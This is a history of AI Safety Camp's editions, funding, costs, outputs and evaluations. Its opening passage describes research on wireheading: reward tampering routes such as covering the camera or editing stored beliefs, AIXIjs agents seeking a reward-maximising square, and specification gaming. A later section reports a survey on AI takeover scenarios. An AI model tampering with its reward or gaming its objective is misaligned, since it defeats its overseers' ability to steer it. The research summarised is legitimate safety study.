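| Observation function | Change the camera software so that every room looks clean | If reward depends on observations |
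| Belief | Edit the stored belief to "the room is clean" | If reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update function | Change the code so that any evidence leads to that belief | If reward depends on beliefs |

The last column is the most useful part of the scheme because it shows how fixing one weakness can create another. Suppose a room contains ten pieces of dirt. At each step, the robot can remove one piece, and it then loses a point for every piece it still sees. If it cleans, it loses 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45 points over ten steps, but it loses none if it covers its camera at the first step.

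Bill Hibbard had suggested basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead. With this reward, a robot that covers its camera still believes there are ten pieces of dirt, so it loses 100 points over ten steps and does better by cleaning. But if the robot can find this belief in its memory and change the ten to zero, it again loses nothing. Perfect reasoning from evidence would not prevent this, because the robot changes the belief directly.

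The argument assumes that the agent maximises whatever reward it will register later. An agent that judged its plans by its current reward function and beliefs would predict that the dirt would still be there after the edit, so it would see no benefit in making it.

The team tested four of the six routes, omitting the two that involve beliefs. They used the software from John Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017), which runs a simplified version of AIXI on a small board. The agent receives a small penalty for moving, a larger one for hitting a wall, and, with some probability, a high reward on a square that holds a dispenser. Aslanides had already added a blue square that replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the program can safely handle, about 10^16. Majha and colleagues made new versions of the square that altered the reward function, the observations or the observation function.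 On boards from 7 to 20 squares wide, agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue square, while weaker ones sometimes failed to.

This result matches the theory, but any other would have been surprising. Aslanides had already called wireheading "almost by definition" the rational choice for an agent that maximises reward. The agents also knew the board's layout from the start, except for the dispenser's position, so the tests give little evidence of whether a system could discover such an opportunity by itself.

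Majha and colleagues also proposed a formal definition. Let Π_D be the set of policies of an agent that can affect only the state of the world, and Π_P the set for an agent that can also affect its own parts. The second agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if Π_D ≠ Π_P in every environment that offers both kinds of policy. It is "strongly" wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets share no policies, which means it always wireheads. The researchers admit they don't know how to tell these two classes apart reliably. Their definition may also cover harmless changes, such as an agent improving its own camera software.

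They conjectured that all misalignment is either wireheading or specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a badly chosen reward. Their example of specification gaming is a program that circled one spot in a boat-racing game to collect points and never finished the race. The conjecture now looks too narrow because it leaves out goal misgeneralisation, the subject of a later paper that AI Safety Camp lists from its fifth edition. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained with a correct reward learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. The agent has not tampered with anything or found a flaw in the reward.

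Other writers use the word "wireheading" more narrowly. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct tampering with the reward signal, the first route in the table, and has separate names for tampering with the reward function and with its inputs. The distinction is useful because a robot can cover its camera without access to its own code, and because the remedies differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, and concludes that preventing it requires systems that cannot gain control of their reward signals, so a better-written reward would not be enough.

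The paper appeared within seven weeks of the camp, and Majha and colleagues published it at an AI safety workshop in Macao that August. The Prague team presented its work on corrupted rewards at the same workshop.

### The funder's doubts

In one round, the LTFF gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, including $25,000 to the camp. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the grant, had heard "broadly good things" from past participants and thought the camp encouraged rigorous reasoning and clear explanation. He also saw few opportunities to work on alignment in Europe. He was not sure he had seen significant results from the earlier camps, but said he had little contact with the European community. He judged the grant a good bet mainly because the camp cost little compared with the good it might do.

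The shortage of alternatives also made the grant riskier. Habryka thought the camp might become the main centre for alignment work in Europe, and that a poor one could then harm the field there for years. He worried most about conflict between people living together, which the reviews he had read suggested had affected many participants at earlier camps. He wanted people who did not get on with the group to have another way into the field.

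Nicole Ross, who worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism's own grants programme, had considered funding the camp and had similar concerns. She worried that a very talented person might have a bad experience or find the other participants weak, and leave with a low opinion of AI safety. She also pointed out that any residential programme could face serious problems such as sexual harassment, and that the organisers might need outside help to handle them.

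The organisers applied again within months for a fourth camp. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), they acknowledged the risk of personal conflict and of discouraging capable people. As safeguards, they offered contact points on site and an anonymous one outside the camp, and they paid attention to participants' well-being during the online phases too. Average scores from the first three camps do not suggest widespread conflict, since participants rated their own teams between 4.12 and 4.43 and each other between 4.27 and 4.6. But one serious incident might barely change an average, and somebody who had a very bad time may not fill in the form.

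The fund gave $41,000, although Habryka was less certain about this grant than about any other he recommended in the round. He had little evidence about the last two camps and generally expected work of this kind to be poor. He was encouraged that the Prague participants had, as he understood it, all produced something. But he had not seen any alignment researcher comment on it, perhaps because code repositories take a long time to read. He thought feedback from experienced people was one of the most important things for newcomers, and that a lack of mentoring might explain some of the weaknesses he saw in the camp's output.

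After approving the grant, Habryka learned that some of the feedback he had received was about the Human-aligned AI Summer School, which had some of the same organisers. This meant he had "even less information" than he had thought. He did not say which comments he had misattributed, so it is unclear whether the mistake also affected his earlier worries about conflict. In April he had wanted to talk to the organisers before renewing the grant, but the new application came sooner than he expected and he did not find time.

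Both grants therefore rested more on low cost and a lack of alternatives than on evidence that the camps worked. As evidence, the organisers had two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts, and they planned a larger survey of past participants. They conceded that it was hard to know what those people would have done without the camp. Habryka wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more closely, though the LTFF made a grant for the Toronto camp that November.

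### From fourth camp to research programme

The application for the fourth camp already proposed a different format, with a workshop of three or four days for choosing projects and forming teams, then several weeks of online work, and finally a retreat of six or seven days. By the time Habryka explained the grant, the organisers were renaming the camp the AI Safety Research Program (AISRP). They had also arranged for experienced alignment researchers to attend the workshop, which made him more optimistic.

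The AI Safety Research Program ran from October 2019 to March 2020, according to its own account, *AISRP 2019*. Forty-four people completed the application, which required a written research proposal, and the organisers accepted 20. The participants spent two weeks commenting on each other's ideas online, then met for five days at Luckley Farm near Oxford. Ten senior researchers, some of whom stayed for only part of the workshop, gave talks and discussed the proposals with them. By the end, the participants had formed six teams.

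Each team then had two weeks to finish its proposal and comment on the other teams' proposals, and worked remotely for the next ten weeks. The teams met again for an eight-day retreat near Prague, where each drafted a technical report and a plan for further research. They had three more weeks to finish their drafts.

Much of this answered complaints from the earlier camps. Participants in Prague had found many topics too vague, and AISRP's applicants had to propose something specific to get a place. Teams formed in person after days of discussion instead of over hurried calls. The programme also had many deadlines and deliverables, which some earlier participants had asked for. Above all, teams got expert advice while they could still change their questions, which the Gran Canaria organisers had been unable to arrange.

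The new design also had drawbacks. The grant alone came to $2,050 per participant, more than twice what the camp near Madrid had cost per head, and the programme took fewer people than the 25 to 30 given in the application. Participants had to travel twice, and the ten weeks of remote work were longer than the online preparation for Gran Canaria or Prague, which participants had rated poorly. AI Safety Camp's statistics include no survey scores for AISRP, so it is hard to judge whether participants found the format better.

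The organisers of the Toronto camp did not count AISRP as an AI Safety Camp. Their announcement, *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020*, refers to "three successful European camps", and Toronto became the fourth camp overall.

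## Toronto 2020: a residential camp moved online

The organisers planned the fourth camp as the first in North America. In *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020* they invited early-career AI researchers, and people hoping to switch into AI safety from other fields, to Toronto in early May. Attendance would be free, and the LTFF would pay for room and board. The EA Forum reference page *AI Safety Camp* dates the announcement to 7 January 2020. Applicants had until 19 January, an extended deadline.

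The organisers were Cynthia Yoon, Nix Goldowsky-Dill, Sebastian Kosch, JJ Hepburn, Andrew Player, Colin Bested and Remmelt Ellen. Kosch and Hepburn had attended the camp near Madrid as participants, and only Ellen had organised a camp before. They announced no venue or local host, and it isn't clear which of the seven lived in Toronto.

The LTFF paid its grant of $29,000 on 22 November 2019. Habryka (2019), who had wanted a closer investigation before any further grant, supported this one because he had contacted more past participants, whose replies were "overall, quite positive", and because he now thought such programmes mattered more than he had believed. He did not say in his three-sentence explanation how many people he asked or which camps they had attended, so it is hard to tell how thorough the new investigation was.

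The fund's list of grants names the camp "AI Safety Camp Toronto", but Habryka calls it "AI Safety Camp #5" in his explanation. The fund probably still counted the AI Safety Research Program as the fourth camp, although the organisers did not.

### Ten days in video rooms

Thirty-six people applied, about half as many as for the camp near Madrid. COVID-19 can hardly explain the drop, since the deadline was in January. The organisers accepted 32 (89%), a higher share than at any earlier camp. They had budgeted $40,253, or about $1,260 for each person accepted, which would have made Toronto by far the most expensive camp so far.

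By 18 April the organisers had cancelled the event in Toronto and were trying to put together a virtual one, according to the *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar*, a list that a member of the field updated monthly. The online camp ran from 1 to 10 May, with 24 people in six teams working together in video rooms on Lifesize, a conferencing service. A quarter of those accepted did not take part, compared with 26% to 30% at the first three camps, so the move online does not seem to have put many people off.

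The organisers had raised $40,014 and spent $11,162 of it, or $465 per participant. They did not publish a breakdown. At the exchange rate of the time, $465 was about €430, only a fifth less than the Prague camp had cost per head with ten days of food and lodging. Cancelled bookings might account for some of the spending, but the 2021 camp, which was online from the start, cost almost the same at $463 per head. Software alone can't explain the 2020 figure, because AI Safety Camp recorded running costs of only $67 per head in 2022.

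### Goals, rewards and preferences

AI Safety Camp lists outputs from four of the six teams. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang studied goal-directedness, which is what it means for a system to pursue a goal. The title of one of their posts, "Focus: you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals", separates having a goal from being good at reaching it. For example, a weak chess player is still trying to win. The distinction matters because many arguments about dangerous AI assume a system that pursues goals, and a test that measured only success would miss a system that pursued its goals badly.

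Three of the four went on working together after the camp and published a second series of posts. The extent of the camp's contribution is doubtful, since Shimi was already working on the subject before applying and, in Ellen's opinion, would probably have written about as much without it. Collman wasn't entirely new to the field either, as the LTFF had given him $10,000 to study AI safety debate in the same round as the camp's grant.

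Anton Makiievskyi, Liang Zhou and Max Chiswick worked on reward learning, in which a system learns from people what to aim for. A reward learned in one set of situations may be wrong in others. The team assessed this using procedurally generated games, in which a program builds new levels. Researchers can train a system on some levels and test it on others.

The other technical team (Mislav Juric, Taylor Kulp-McDowall, Arun Raja, Riccardo Volpato and Nevan Wichers) worked on extracting human preferences in a form a machine could use. They published a blog post and some software. AI Safety Camp lists the software under the 2021 edition, so the team seems to have kept working for some time after its ten days together.

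### Which catastrophe do researchers expect?

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently leaves humanity far short of its potential. Several new accounts of how this might happen had appeared, mostly in blog posts, and it was no longer clear which ones experts believed. In August 2020, three months after the camp, the team wrote to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, along with some independent ones. Seventy-five (56%) replied, as the team reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

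Survey respondents had to suppose that a catastrophe had happened because of AI, and then divide the probability between five scenarios and "other". They were not asked how likely a catastrophe was. One scenario was a takeover by a superintelligent AI after a very rapid rise in its abilities. Two others also involved misaligned systems gaining control of the future, and the last two were war and deliberate misuse.

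The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed a good deal despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The team also found that the typical distance from the average answer was between 9 and 18 percentage points. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points, so opinion was divided but well short of completely polarised.

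Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field, although the median respondent still put half the probability on the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

One reader objected to the definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which covered any that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war that a safe and powerful AI would have prevented if built in time. A second reader said it made no sense to combine the risks of too much AI and too little, because they call for opposite responses. The team replied that they had meant to include both but should have made this clear. They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped, and advised readers to take the results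 "with a grain of salt". The most reliable finding is probably that respondents disagreed, though some of them may have read the question differently.

The team said the project came out of both AI Safety Camp and a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute. It received $5,000 from the LTFF. The organisers credit the survey to the 2020 camp. But Sam, a participant, wrote in a comment on the fundraiser for the eleventh AI Safety Camp that he had met his collaborators at AISC3 and would probably not have done the survey otherwise. The survey's date fits the organisers' version better. The team published only a shortened account of the results and shared the full results privately. According to the organisers' list, this was partly out of concern about bad publicity.

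### Comparing the four camps

| | Gran Canaria | Prague | Madrid area | Online, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 27 | 28 | 24 |
| Teams | 5 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Cost per head | €579 | €547 | €750 | $465 |
| Survey replies | 20 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
| Preparation phase (out of 5) | 3.59 | 3.33 | 3.85 | 3.83 |
| Camp overall (out of 5) | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.46 | 3.83 (reworded) |

The overall score fell by 0.63 when the camp moved online. Part of the drop may come from a change in wording, because the organisers had previously asked how people felt about the camp, and in 2020 they asked how satisfied people were with it. Someone can have warm feelings about ten days that were not very satisfactory. Chance is a less likely explanation. If individual scores were typically about one point from the average, chance alone would make the average scores of groups of 25 and 19 people differ by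 roughly 0.3, about half the actual drop.

Participants were also less willing to recommend the online camp to a friend. Their average rating was 8.44 out of 10, compared with 4.58 out of 5 for the camp near Madrid. AI Safety Camp doubled the Madrid rating to 9.16, which gives a drop of 0.72. If both scales start at 1, doubling slightly overstates the drop because it turns the lowest Madrid rating into a 2. Matching both ends of the scales instead gives a Madrid rating of about 9.06 and a drop of about 0.6. The drop is modest, but together with the overall score it suggests that people liked the online camp somewhat less.

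The move online may not have been why participants liked the camp less. The preparation phase had always taken place online, and its score hardly changed. But the score for team formation, which had also happened before participants met, fell from 4.27 to 3.83, so a score could drop by nearly half a point for reasons unrelated to the venue. Nearly all the organisers were new, and they had to redesign the event in a hurry during a pandemic. Satisfaction with socialising, which one would most expect to suffer online, was 3.39, slightly higher than the 3.31 near Madrid.

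Ellen later called AISC3 and AISC4 the lowest-quality editions. Ellen was burned out during AISC3, which took place "across rooms in a Spanish hotel", and AISC4 had to switch quickly to a virtual format. Ellen also mentioned their shoestring budgets, but a lack of money is an odd explanation for the 2020 camp, which left 72% of its money unspent. The organisers seem to have been much shorter of time than of money.

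Some participants still got a lot from it. Chris Leong wrote that the 2020 camp had been of "immense value" as a chance to debate AI safety with knowledgeable peers, though the comment was on a fundraising page, where satisfied people are more likely to comment. Leong later returned to lead a project. Of four more experienced participants whose opinions the organisers noted, two were very happy with their teams and the others' views were unclear.

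The 2020 form also had a new question, which the organisers kept in later years. It asked how likely people were to contact someone from the camp for help:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on their own team | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.21 | 4.06 | 4.11 |
| Someone outside their team | 3.28 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| People joining teams | 24 | 22 | 45 | 65 | 122 |

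All five of these camps were online, so comparing them can't show whether participants would have made more contacts outside their team by meeting in person. The camps also grew, and a participant can get to know most of 24 people but not most of 122. Size doesn't explain the first drop, from 2020 to 2021, but the 2021 camp spread its work over four months instead of ten days. The organisers never asked the same question at a residential camp, which they would have needed to do to measure the effect of living together.

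### Back to Loutí, and growth online

The $28,852 left over from Toronto paid for the entire 2021 camp, which raised no new money and still had $18,660 at the end. One of the 2021 teams wrote the paper on goal misgeneralisation.

AI Safety Camp held one more residential edition, at Loutí from 9 to 18 October 2022. Kristi Uustalu and Ellen ran it by invitation only. Twelve researchers took part, 11 on site and one remotely, at a cost of about $2,000 each. The dollar and the euro were worth nearly the same that month, so this was almost four times the cost per head of the 2018 camp there. The group was smaller than in 2018, but the total cost had also risen, from €14,762 to about $24,000. That total excludes stipends that the organisers had promised but did not pay because of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund had been one of the programme's largest donors. The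 organisers collected feedback in person and sent out no form, so there are no scores to compare with those from the online camps.

Meanwhile the online camps grew quickly. The 2022 camp received 229 applications, up from 39 a year earlier. Mentors chose the topics in 2022. From 2023, people with a research idea applied to lead a project and then recruited a team for it. This removed the topic-generation stage that had gone badly in Prague, and it let the organisers add projects without much more work. Linsefors reported in AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that the 2024 camp had more participants and fewer staff than any earlier camp. In 2025, 418 people applied to join teams and 156 took part, in 31 teams.

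In 2024, AI Safety Camp's online camp cost about $770 per participant, similar to the residential camp near Madrid. The Madrid camp had spent the money on accommodation, while the 2024 camp paid $93,600 in stipends and recorded only $160 in running costs.

The eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026 and had 27 public projects, according to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*. Members were expected to work ten hours a week, so they could keep a job, which was hard to do during a residential camp. AI Safety Camp then tried to raise $126,000 for the basic costs of a twelfth edition, also remote.

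### The Arb assessment

The organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 to estimate what the camps had achieved. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They estimated the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

They used two kinds of evidence. For the first, they looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all held online. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. The researchers then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101. AI Safety Camp counts only 91 participants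 at these three camps, so the 101 probably include some people who were accepted but did not take part.

The second kind of evidence was a survey of participants from every edition, answered by 24 people, about a tenth of those who had attended. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Four out of 24 is 17%, but people whose lives the camp changed are more likely to answer. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6%. The estimate of 5–10% lies between these figures, and Holton gave it a 70% chance of being right.

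The cost estimate is less certain than the published range suggests. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets, from $60,000 to $300,000. With five to ten new researchers a year, the cost per new researcher could be anywhere from $6,000 to $60,000. The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from pairing the smaller budget with the lower success rate and the larger budget with the higher one. The organisers nevertheless quoted it in a January 2024 fundraising appeal, where they warned that the current camp might be the last.

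Holton had expected nearly all participants to enter the field anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp. But the study had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants, and it counted publications without judging their quality. It also assumed that the camps did no harm to participants or the field. The LTFF had worried about such harm, so the study can't settle the fund's doubts.

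The results are weak evidence about the camps of 2018 and 2019, because the career research left them out and the survey replies are not broken down by edition. Jan Kulveit, who had helped organise the Prague camp, commented that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one thing. Holton agreed that the early ones were a special case. AI safety was more obscure then, so applicants were probably more committed to begin with, and the location also affected who came.

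Arb had ties to the camp that could have biased its assessment. Its directors, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, had been participants at Gran Canaria and Prague respectively, and Yagudin is a named author of the assessment. After publication, Arb added a note disclosing that both are alumni with friends in the community. According to the note, Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. In Arb's copy on LessWrong, another forum, this note does not appear between the statement that the organisers commissioned the work and the summary. The note also omits that AI Safety Camp counts Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. The assessment gives Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced.

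Leech's own comments are more useful for judging whether living together mattered. He wrote that the camp had mainly given him a "hero licence", meaning social encouragement and less uncertainty about whether to try. He guessed that this works 20 times better in person and that perhaps a quarter of his cohort needed it. A count of publications would not measure this benefit.
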